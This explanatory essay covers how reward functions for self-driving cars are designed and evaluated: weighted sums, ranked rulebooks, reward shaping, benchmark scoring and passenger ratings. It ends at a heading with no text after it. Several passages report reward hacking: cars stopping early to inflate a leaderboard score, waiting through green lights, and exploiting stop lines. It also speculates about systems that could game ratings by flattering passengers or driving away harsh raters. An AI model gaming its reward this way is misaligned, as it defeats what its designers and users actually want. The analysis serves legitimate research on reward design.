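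Governments already put a price on small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce such risks. If 10 million people would each pay $1.30 to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of dying, they would pay $13 million in total to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. The example below uses a round $13 million to allow for later rises in prices and incomes.

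A car could save two minutes by overtaking a slow truck. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the saving is worth $0.67. If overtaking adds a 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone, that risk costs $1.30, so the car should stay behind the truck. It should overtake only if the added risk is below about 1 in 20 million. For comparison, at the death rate that RAND used in 2016, the risk of a death over an entire 10 km trip is about 1 in 15 million.

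The arithmetic is simple, but the car can't observe a risk of 1 in 10 million, so it would need a model to estimate the risk of this manoeuvre. A twofold error in that estimate could reverse the decision.

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. For a passenger whose time is worth $200 an hour, the same two minutes are worth $6.67, so the car should overtake. But the added risk may fall on an oncoming cyclist, who gains nothing. A designer could remove the effect of wealth by using one value of time for everyone, just as a single value of a statistical life applies to everyone. Whether to do so is a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from market prices.

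Pricing each objective separately and adding the prices still produces a weighted sum, so the balanced drive can't score highest this way either. The designer would instead have to ask people what they would pay for whole drives.

### Ranking objectives

A designer can rank objectives instead of weighting them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, describes a method that they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores a drive by how badly the drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit could be the time spent above it, and the score for harming people could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. When a car can't avoid breaking a rule, the score still favors breaking it as little as possible.

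A rulebook is a set of these rules with some ranked above others. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly than B. For example, if "no collisions" ranks above "no crossing double lines", a car will cross the line to avoid an obstacle it can't stop for.

The designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stay in its path and be blocked, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a little or a lot. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest. Keeping clear of obstacles and staying in lane are in between, with neither ranked above the other. So squeezing past and crossing the boundary are both better than being blocked, and a small crossing is better than a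 large one. But squeezing past and the small crossing aren't ranked against each other. Developers can settle that later, perhaps differently in different countries. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set the important priorities after public debate.

The order of the rules can make a crash worse. In one test, the researchers fed the planning software false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and slowly approaching. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane,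 where the impact would be faster. Staying in the lane fits the duty of care that Gerdes describes, since the car doesn't swerve into someone driving lawfully, but the people in the car might have preferred the slower crash.

A strict ranking of objectives generally can't be written as a weighted sum. If safety always comes before comfort, any gain in safety must outweigh any loss of comfort, and no finite weight can guarantee that when the gain can be arbitrarily small. If the safety objective only checks whether a path avoids a collision, all the paths that do so tie, and the lower objectives can decide between them. But if it compares estimates of crash risk, ties almost never occur, so the lower objectives would hardly ever matter and the ranking would nearly always favor staying parked.

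Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, deal with this by adding a tolerance. Their car ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, it predicts the range of returns each action might lead to. If the ranges for two actions differ by less than the tolerance, the car treats the actions as tied and compares them on the next objective.

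The researchers tested this in CARLA, at intersections that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. They compared it with a standard learning method that used a weighted sum of the same five objectives. In the table, a density of 1 means the maximum number of other vehicles the test allowed.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranking | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranking |
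|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

Ranking helped most in heavy traffic, but the car still crashed in about a third of those drives even though safety was its top priority. A ranking determines which predicted outcome the car prefers, but doesn't by itself make the predictions accurate. The results also depended heavily on the tolerance. When Abouelazm and colleagues doubled it, success in the heaviest traffic fell to 45.5%, barely better than the weighted sum. The tolerance sets how much safety the car will ignore to make progress, so the designer still has to choose a number much like a weight.

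### Multiplying, and the advantage of giving up early

Multiplying the marks would also select the balanced drive, since 10 × 0 and 0 × 10 are both 0 while 4 × 4 is 16. The marks don't need a common unit, because doubling the scale for comfort would double every product and leave the order the same. A smooth ride also can't make up for a crash, because a zero for safety makes the whole score zero.

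Multiplying penalties becomes a problem when each mistake multiplies the score again. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. The factor was 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The table shows the score of a car that hits a vehicle every 2 km on a 10 km route. The last column applies an average penalty per kilometre instead.

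| Car stops after | Share of route | Collisions | Score | Score with penalty per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.2 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.155 |
| 4 km | 0.4 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |
| 6 km | 0.6 | 3 | 0.130 | 0.465 |
| 10 km | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 0.775 |

Under the original rule, the car scores nearly twice as much by stopping at 4 km as by finishing the route. In general, with a factor of 0.6 per collision, stopping early raises the car's score if the expected number of collisions on the whole route is more than about two.

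Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found and exploited this flaw in version 2.0 of the leaderboard. They calculated that their software should stop after 1.18 km on routes averaging about 10 km, and programmed it to stop after 1.5 km. On the public test routes, this raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100 without improving its driving, even though its average completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%.

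None of the leading entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1% of the official routes on average. The researchers infer that all of these entries were stopping early, on purpose or not, although some of the cars may have got stuck. In their own case, the researchers found the loophole with a formula, so the car didn't have to learn it.

They proposed the penalty per kilometre in the last column, which makes finishing the route the best choice no matter how often the car crashes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this corrected score for long routes. The leaderboard has since changed its own penalty formula to encourage cars to finish, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

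### Shaping and tuning

Most designers also reward behaviour that they think will help the car learn, which is called reward shaping. A car may drive for a long time before it first reaches a destination, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists such sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, keeping in the same lane and steering straight.

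Staying in the centre of the lane and avoiding lane changes are usually good habits, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues contrast these habits with the cost of fuel, which people do want to reduce. If fuel cost is weighted correctly, using less fuel at the expense of something else can be a good trade. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so giving up anything else for it makes the drive worse.

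*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of a popular shaped reward called Roach, which rewards the car at every step for driving at the right speed. At a red light, that speed is zero. Lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car sometimes learned to wait through the green light because it could easily earn more reward by standing still through another long red. Most versions eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

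Shaping can guide learning without changing which policy is best. In the best-known method for doing this, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, the designer gives every situation a score and rewards the car for the change in that score at each step. This works because the changes cancel out over a drive, as they do in the share-of-route formula. To use a method like this, the designer has to write down the true reward and the shaping reward separately. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail clearly used shaping, but none of the eight explicitly described that separation.

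Designers also adjust the whole formula after watching how the car drives. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and changed the weights or the objectives until they liked the result. This catches obvious failures, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that most designers then train the car for longer, which may give it time to find a loophole that never appeared during tuning. Tuning the reward this way also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used for tuning.

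Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two cases. Designers can adjust shaping rewards this way if they keep them separate from the true reward, and they can correct the true reward when they learn something about what they want by watching the car. A designer who sees a car frighten its passengers by braking late has learned that comfort includes more than low jerk. But a designer who raises the reward for progress only because the car was learning slowly has changed the goal to suit the algorithm.

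A formula that grows this way can easily count the same thing twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. If a crash does $5,000 of damage to the car and both penalties include it, the formula deducts $10,000. The designer can fix this by splitting the collision penalty into injuries, damage to other people's property and damage to the car, and then removing the last part. Deleting either penalty entirely would leave injuries or ordinary wear uncounted.

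### A procedure to replace trial and error

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure that someone without experience of reinforcement learning could follow. The person first lists everything they want from the task, then keeps asking why each item matters until they reach things they want for their own sake. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", which already removes some double counting. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less discomfort.

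The person then chooses measurable outcomes that stand in for these objectives. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration in seconds for time, dollars for cost, a satisfaction score for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk for collisions. Peak acceleration and jerk are poor proxies for collisions because hard braking that saves a pedestrian's life produces a high peak, while hitting the pedestrian may hardly slow a two-tonne car. For proxies that a car could game, Shi and Knox recommend using several at once, so that the car can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the person wants.

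The next step is to remove redundant measures with a diagram of causes and effects. Each measure has a burden, such as the effort of collecting it. A measure is covered if the designer includes it in the reward or has covered all of its direct causes, and the goal is to find the set with the lowest total burden that covers everything the person cares about. For example, suppose hard braking causes brake wear, and hard braking and cabin temperature together cause discomfort. If the burden is 1 each for measuring braking and temperature, 4 for measuring wear and 10 for surveying passengers, the designer can cover both wear and discomfort by measuring braking and temperature, for a total of 2 instead of 14. An existing algorithm for cutting a network in two with the lowest total burden can find this set quickly, even for large diagrams.

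This saves effort, but it makes the reward depend more on the causes of outcomes and less on the outcomes themselves. Knox and colleagues advised designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. A penalty on hard braking comes close to the reward shaping they warned about. A designer who knows the causes of discomfort also has to work out how they combine. For instance, hard braking might bother a passenger much more in a hot car, and a weighted sum of braking and temperature wouldn't capture that.

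The final step sets the weights by asking a person to compare made-up drives. For example, they might choose between a 20-minute trip with three hard brakes and a 23-minute trip with none. Someone who chooses the longer trip minds each brake more than a minute's delay, which rules out every set of weights that penalizes a brake less than a minute's delay. The procedure picks each new question to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If the right value is between 0 and 16 minutes per brake, ten perfect halvings would narrow it to within a second. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, so a formula with a dozen terms would remain manageable. These comparisons are a simple case of fitting a reward to human choices.

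Shi and Knox report no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts can follow the procedure or whether cars trained on the result would drive better. The procedure assumes that every objective has a measurable proxy, that someone can work out what causes what, and that a weighted sum is good enough. They defend the weighted sum by arguing that designers can build any complications into the measures themselves. For example, a designer could define "the lower of the speed and comfort marks" as a measure, so that the balanced drive could get the highest total, but the designer would first have to know that such a measure was needed.

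The procedure also cannot detect a wrong answer. Each question concerns only the weights that earlier answers left open, so the answers never conflict, which Shi and Knox list as an advantage. But if a tired person gets the first question wrong, that answer rules out the correct weights, and every later answer will still be consistent with it. Asking some questions twice would reveal the error but would make the interview longer.

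### The case for a short reward

Some researchers think that long lists of objectives are part of the problem. The CaRL system rewards a car for only one thing, which is completing the route:

reward at step t = percentage of route completed in that step × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are 1 when the car behaves well and lower when it breaks a softer rule, such as by speeding. A collision or another serious infraction ends the drive. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and otherwise 0. The car can earn at most 100 points, so it gains nothing by waiting at green lights. Unlike on the leaderboard, the factors apply only to the current step, so earlier mistakes don't reduce the reward for continuing to drive.

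With small batches of experience for each update, the simple reward led to a driving score of 21 out of 100, compared with 34 for the Roach reward. When Jaeger and colleagues made the batches four times larger, the score with the simple reward rose to 38 and the score with Roach's fell to 2. On many routes, the car trained on the Roach reward had learned not to drive, since it could collect points for its position and direction without moving.

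Large batches make it practical to train on many simulators at once. The researchers increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million, and the simple reward reached a score of 64. Roach with its published settings scored 22, but it had far less training. When both were trained for 10 million steps with the better batch size for each, the simple reward led by only 38 to 34. Its main advantage was that it kept working as training increased. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios that a real car wouldn't have.

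Like most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues audited, CaRL gives a higher score to crashing halfway along a route (50 − 1 = 49) than to staying parked (0). CaRL's developers kept the crash penalty small to help early training, but an owner would not want the car to use the same formula to decide whether to set off in a snowstorm.

GigaFlow (Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) is the other main example of learning at scale. It uses self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars and learn from one another. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Training varied the weights in the reward function and gave the policy the current weights as input, so a single network learned many driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues call the resulting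 policies robust.

GigaFlow is therefore weaker evidence for short rewards than CaRL. It shows that a designer can put off choosing the weights, but someone still has to choose the range to train on and the weights to use on the road. Other teams have also found its success hard to repeat. Sisask et al. built on its ideas, aiming to drive in Tartu, Estonia, but their cars exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

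Distelzweig and colleagues compared a short reward, which covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with a long one that added terms such as comfort and lane position. They trained both by self-play for up to 100 billion steps in total across all simulated cars. Cars trained on the short reward almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves. In traffic that followed a simple rule-based model, their collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't steadily improve with more training. The long reward had the same problem, with an even larger gap, so adding objectives didn't teach the cars to deal with unfamiliar drivers.

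### What a high benchmark score says about the owner's wishes

On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they could react. These were the best results of any purely learned planner in the comparison, and close to the best rule-based planner's 92.8 and 92.1. Replaying the original human drives scored 93.5 in the first test but only 80.3 in the second, because a recording can't respond when other vehicles behave differently. CaRL's higher score in the second test therefore doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

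The test is also fairly easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner could do well on it just by following the lane and checking for collisions. On 1,000 harder scenes they selected from Waymo's recordings, a leading rule-based planner scored 24 in simple rule-based traffic, and the policy trained on their short reward scored 45.

That policy reached more of its destinations in these scenes, but it scored only 39 on nuPlan's comfort measure, compared with 95 for the rule-based planner. On another set of unusual scenarios, the two planners had almost the same overall score (42.1 and 41.7), but their comfort scores were 11 and 94. An owner choosing by overall score would miss a difference in comfort that passengers would quickly notice.

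Benchmark designers also choose weights to combine objectives. In the score that Distelzweig and colleagues designed, a drive gets zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, lane alignment counts for 50%, staying centred for 30% and comfort for 20%. A car that makes its passenger sick on every trip could still score 80%. The researchers don't report asking passengers whether lane alignment matters 2.5 times as much to them as comfort.

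Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's reward so that the best policy for the reward would also be the best for the benchmark. A high score is therefore good evidence that the car does what the benchmark's designers wanted. It is weaker evidence that the car does what its owner would want, especially on comfort, because the researchers set wide comfort limits and say the result might not be comfortable in a real car. All of these results come from simulators, so no passengers could rate the ride.

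## Passenger ratings and reputation

A passenger who rates a ride weighs the length of the trip, the braking, and anything else that happened, and gives one score, so the designer does not have to list the objectives or choose their weights. This is the main argument for using people's approval as all or part of the reward.

Passengers notice failures that a reward function could easily leave out. *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride and left a rider* (Lambert, 2026) reports a series of botched pickups and drop-offs in Texas. A reward function that starts when the passenger gets in would not penalize a pickup in the wrong place. The loudest complaints came from Tesla ambassadors and repeat owners, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain them.

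Passengers' feedback may also change how people drive. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, in *Do digital platforms reduce moral hazard?*, compared taxi and Uber trips with the same start, destination and time. On metered airport routes, taxi drivers drove 8% further than Uber drivers. Uber combined ratings with live monitoring and an easy way for riders to complain, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

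### Stars, surveys, repeat use and reputation

A company can see people's approval in four main forms: star ratings of single rides, more detailed surveys of a chosen group, repeat use by riders, and its reputation among the general public, including people who have never used its service. The table applies the five tests of measurability to each.

| Test | Star rating | Survey | Repeat use | Public reputation |
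|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Only if the passenger leaves one | Only from people who answer | Yes, in booking records | Indirectly, through polls and news coverage |
| Frequent | Once per ride at most | A few times a year | Once per booking | Rare events can dominate |
| Prompt | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Days to months | Weeks to years |
| Attributable to the driving | Weakly | Better, if the questions are specific | Weakly; fares and waits matter too | Very weakly |
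| Hard to game | No; the operator can coax or select raters | Depends on who chooses the sample | Harder, though discounts help | Harder, though publicity helps |

Surveys are best for identifying which aspects of the service passengers like or dislike because they can include a separate question for each. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* has separate questions about perceived safety, ease of use, ride quality, and comfort and trust. It also includes people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. Repeat use is harder to fake than a star rating because the rider has to pay for another trip.

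All four are much less frequent and prompt than speedometer readings. Even the star rating, the quickest of them, gives the car only one number for the 12,000 decisions in a 20-minute ride. If a passenger takes off a star because the car braked too late in the fourteenth minute, the learning algorithm has to compare many rides to find what the low-rated ones have in common.

### How many ratings it takes

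A company with two versions of its driving software could assign rides to them at random and compare the average ratings. The number of ratings it needs depends on how much ratings vary and how small a difference it wants to detect:

ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars and the true difference is 0.02 stars, the company needs 2 × 7.84 × 25² = 9,800 rated rides in each group.

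If 30% of passengers leave a rating, about the share on UberX (Uber's standard service), the company needs roughly 33,000 rides per group, or 66,000 in total. Waymo's California fleet could finish this test in a day and a half at its September pace of about 51,000 rides a day.

The same test would take the owner of a single car more than six years. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that the daily trip count for robotaxis on its platform is often between the mid-20s and low 30s. At 28 trips a day, one car would collect about eight ratings a day.

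Halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it, so small improvements soon require a great many ratings. By the same formula, 25 ratings per group are enough to detect a large difference, such as 0.4 stars.

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This is partly because sorting sellers into types is easier than measuring small differences between them. A robotaxi company would similarly need few ratings to discover that a new version was very bad, but many more to choose between two good ones.

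### What Uber's ratings measure

The best evidence on whether ratings reflect driving comes from human drivers. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) compared star ratings with data from drivers' phones on 7.85 million UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. The phones recorded speed and acceleration every two seconds, and Uber's software estimated whether the driver was handling the phone. Passengers rated 29.8% of the trips.

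Heavy traffic might cause more braking and also put the passenger in a worse mood. To reduce the influence of such conditions, the researchers compared trips with similar starting points, destinations and times of the week, and compared each driver's trips with one another. The table shows how much the average rating changed when each measure rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between trips.

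| Measure | Change in rating (stars) |
|---|---|
| Duration, compared with Uber's estimate | −0.0233 |
| Distance, compared with Uber's estimate | −0.0105 |
| Speed on the fastest parts of the trip | −0.0061 |
| Handling the phone | −0.0056 |
| Hard acceleration | −0.0044 |
| Hard braking | −0.0040 |
| Speed on the slowest parts of the trip | +0.0044 |

Nearly all of these changes are in the expected direction. Passengers preferred quick, direct trips at a steady speed, with little hard braking and a driver who didn't use the phone. But the effects are tiny. One standard deviation more hard braking lowered the rating by 0.004 stars. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take 245,000 ratings per group, or about a month of rides at Waymo's September pace in California.

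The researchers also combined braking, acceleration, speed and phone use into a single driving score, measured in stars. UberX trips scored 0.0035 stars, or 0.16 standard deviations, higher than similar taxi trips. One standard deviation of driving quality therefore corresponded to only about 0.02 stars, the difference in the 9,800-ride example.

The later version of the study, *Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2024), did not support the earlier comparison with taxis. It found that UberX and taxi drivers behaved comparably. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) explains that UberX drivers did better on speeding, braking and convenient pickups, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. The overall result depends on how these measures are weighted.

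Ratings depended much more on the passenger than on the driver. Among drivers and passengers with more than 20 trips each, consistent differences between passengers accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, differences between drivers for about 5%, and the type of trip for 4%. The rest was unexplained. For the driving score, drivers accounted for 36% of the variation and passengers for 3%.

Passengers may not care much how they are driven, or they may care but rarely bother to show it in a rating. If almost everyone gives five stars unless something goes wrong, a slightly jerky ride gets the same score as a perfect one. The researchers describe Uber's ratings in much this way.

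Unhappy passengers were also slightly more likely to leave a rating. Uber's app used to show a rating screen after every trip, but after a recent change to the app, the share of trips with a rating fell from about 60% to 30%. Such a change could move the average even if the driving stayed the same. For example, suppose 90 passengers in 100 would give five stars and ten would give three. If all of them respond, the average is 4.8. If only 25 of the satisfied passengers and five of the dissatisfied ones respond, it is 4.67. Testing both versions of the software at the same time avoids mistaking this drop for a decline in driving quality.

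### Why nearly everybody gets five stars

In other marketplaces, ratings have risen over time without a matching rise in satisfaction. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the paper examines.

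To check whether the freelancers had simply got better, the researchers used the written comments that employers left with their ratings. They trained a model to predict the number of stars from the words in early comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose too, but much less than the actual ones, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase over six years to inflation. Employers who described work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 by 2015.

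The website also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who privately answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave at least four stars.

After ten months the website began publishing averages of the private scores, grouped so that freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. This removed most of the risk of retaliation, but the private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers were trying not to harm the freelancer's prospects. As low scores became rarer, each one did more damage, which made employers still more reluctant to give them.

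This might be less of a problem for robotaxis, because a three-star rating doesn't threaten anyone's job. Filippas and colleagues suggest that the impersonal nature of product reviews could explain why they are more spread out. Waymo's early ratings fit this idea. In 2019 its passengers gave five stars to 70% of rides in the Phoenix area, according to Digital Trends, compared with nearly 90% of rated UberX trips in the Chicago study. But passengers complained of "weird drop-offs, circuitous routes, and shaky driving", so the ratings may have been lower because the rides were worse.

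Rating inflation does little harm to a test that compares two versions in the same week, since it raises both averages. It is a problem for a company that compares this year's ratings with last year's or trains on ratings collected over several years. Once most passengers give the maximum rating, improving their rides further can't raise their ratings.

### What robotaxi ratings and surveys can show

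The Information obtained the Phoenix figures from a leak and reported that passenger feedback was one of the ways Waymo evaluated its software. Waymo now has far more rides to draw on, and its *2025 year in review* (2025) reports 15 million that year. If 30% of passengers left a rating, a test that split the year's rides between two software versions could detect a difference of about 0.0013 stars, a third of the effect of hard braking on UberX. Ratings from a large fleet can therefore be precise, but a larger sample doesn't remove the biases in who rates and why.

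Published surveys are less precise but cover more people. In a survey by J.D. Power (2024), robotaxi riders rated the experience 8.53 out of 10, and 76% of them were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general population. Riding may have made people more confident, or confident people may have been more likely to ride. Among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but hadn't ridden in one, 34% were confident. Since they hadn't chosen to ride, this is some evidence that exposure itself raises confidence, though people in those cities may differ in other ways.

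A survey like this would be of little use for comparing software versions. According to EVMagz, 773 of its 3,773 respondents lived in cities with robotaxis. A random sample of 773 has a margin of error of about 3.5 points on a percentage near 50, which is probably larger than the effect of most software updates.

Different measures of reputation can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened that year while their willingness to consider using it had grown. A company that rewarded its software for reputation would have to decide which of these to count, and that choice would determine whether the reward rose or fell in 2026.

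### Invisible risks and people who never rate

A passenger can judge a jolt but not a small change in the risk of a crash. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes over about 270 million miles, or one every 320,000 miles. Someone who took two 10 km rides a day would avoid one such crash in about 70 years.

Even if each prevented crash would have turned a five-star rating into a one-star rating, preventing them would raise the average by only about 0.00008 stars. Detecting that increase would take around 650 million ratings in each group. Counting crashes directly is far more efficient.

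Survey answers show the same gap between the crash record and people's impressions. ITS Digest reports that J.D. Power found nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders don't think a robotaxi drives any better than a human. Those who thought it drove worse mentioned collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops. A car trained on such complaints would learn to brake less often, and until someone got hurt, its ratings would improve even if it also ignored some real hazards.

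Passenger ratings can also fail to capture near misses. If the car passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist while the passenger is reading, the passenger may give five stars for a quick and smooth trip. The cyclist knows the most about the near miss but can't rate the ride.

Passenger ratings leave out pedestrians, other drivers and residents. J.D. Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* found in 2023 that only 27% of non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis. A car trained only on passengers' ratings could learn to save time at the expense of people outside the car.

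Taken at face value, the Uber figures in the Chicago table imply that a driver could offset the effect on ratings of nearly six standard deviations more hard braking by making the trip one standard deviation quicker. The relationship surely breaks down long before that, but it shows that a car trained only on ratings would tend to favor speed over smooth braking. Human drivers show signs of the same tendency. UberX drivers braked and accelerated hard less often than taxi drivers, but the gap narrowed in the morning rush hour, when passengers cared more about speed. Athey and colleagues think the drivers were responding to passengers in a hurry.

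### Raising ratings without driving better

Uber warned UberX drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 and could remove those who fell below 4.4. In the 2019 draft of the Chicago study, drivers' ratings were 0.11 stars higher after a warning, but their driving score was only 0.0006 stars higher. The measured changes in driving accounted for about 0.5% of the improvement in ratings.

Some of the rest could have been luck, since a warning follows a run of bad ratings that might have ended anyway. Drivers may also have cleaned their cars or been friendlier, which passengers reasonably value. The driving score also left out routes and pickup points, which Savchuk says improved after warnings. Still, the result shows that a rating can rise a lot with hardly any change in braking, speed or phone use.

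A robotaxi company could also raise its ratings by asking for them only after smooth trips, offering passengers credit just before the rating screen appears, or choosing which passengers to serve. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars and differences between riders account for 30% of the variance, the standard deviation between riders is 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27 stars. Serving riders who are one standard deviation more generous would raise the average by that amount, about twelve times as much as driving one standard deviation better.

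The ways software could learn to inflate its passenger ratings depend on what it controls. A policy that only steers and brakes can't turn away harsh raters, but a system that also assigns cars could learn to give those passengers the longest waits until they stopped booking. If it also talks to passengers, it could learn to flatter them, as chatbots trained on user approval sometimes do.

Some cases are harder to classify. Most people would approve of a screen that reassured passengers by showing what the car had detected. But a screen that showed a clear road when the sensors were uncertain could raise the rating just as much.

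### Sampling, adjustment and repeat custom

Several of these problems have partial solutions. To avoid hearing mainly from unhappy passengers, a company could choose a small share of rides at random and pay those passengers to respond. It could survey pedestrians and residents in the same way. The 0.02-star test needs only 19,600 answers, so a large fleet could run it without surveying most of its passengers. Trained raters could provide even more frequent judgements by scoring short driving clips.

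A company can also adjust ratings for things that the driving didn't cause. *Updates to the Rating System* (Truong and Trivedi, 2017) describes a change to Uber's shared rides, where some passengers had marked drivers down for a talkative fellow passenger or a bad route. Passengers who gave fewer than five stars could now pick a reason, and if they picked one of these, Uber didn't count the rating against the driver. A robotaxi company would want to keep the complaints about routes, since its own software chooses them. A designer also has to think of the reasons on the menu in advance, which brings back some of the original difficulty.

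Harsh and generous raters are easier to correct for. Uber uses a method called CUPED, which predicts each person's result from data collected before an experiment and then analyses the difference between the predicted and actual results. If past ratings showed exactly how generous each rider was, CUPED could remove the 30% of the variation that comes from riders. The 0.02-star test would then need about 6,900 ratings per group instead of 9,800. The reduction would be smaller in practice because many riders have given only a few ratings.

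Predicting the rating from the car's motion reduces the required sample size much more. Athey and colleagues used rated trips to learn how passengers respond to driving, then calculated a driving score for every trip, including unrated ones. The score varies by only 0.02 stars between trips, compared with perhaps 0.5 for the ratings themselves, so detecting the effect of one standard deviation more hard braking would take about 500 trips per group instead of 245,000 ratings.

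*Impact of Driving Behavior on Commuter's Comfort during Cab Rides* (2021) proposes using a passenger's phone to record the driving and relate it to that passenger's comfort. A ride-hailing app could then warn the driver about manoeuvres the passenger dislikes, or match passengers with drivers who suit them. In a robotaxi, the same information could be sent directly to the planning software.

But a predicted rating loses most of the breadth that made ratings attractive, because it depends only on the measurements the designer fed into the model. A botched pickup or a frightened cyclist has no effect on it unless the designer included a measurement of such events. The car would again be maximising a weighted formula, although passengers would have helped to choose the weights. The company would still need to collect real ratings to check that the predictions continued to match them as the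 car's driving changed.

Whether riders return reflects more of what they care about, but small changes in the return rate are hard to detect. Suppose 60% of new riders take another trip within a month, and a better version of the software would raise this to 61%. Detecting the change would take about 38,000 new riders per version. The company would have to give each rider the same version for the whole month, because it couldn't tell which version brought back a rider who had experienced both.

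Riders return for many reasons besides the driving. In its 2024 results, J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* reports that, in one scenario, 77% of robotaxi riders would choose a robotaxi over ordinary ride-hailing if the prices were equal. In practice, prices and waits often differ. Khosrowshahi partly attributes the high number of daily trips per robotaxi to the demand already on Uber's app, and says the cars are still somewhat slower than human drivers. A randomized test removes these influences from the comparison, as long as both groups of riders face the same fares and waits. Even then, how often riders return doesn't reflect the interests of people outside the car, who aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

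### Cruise and the loss of a reputation

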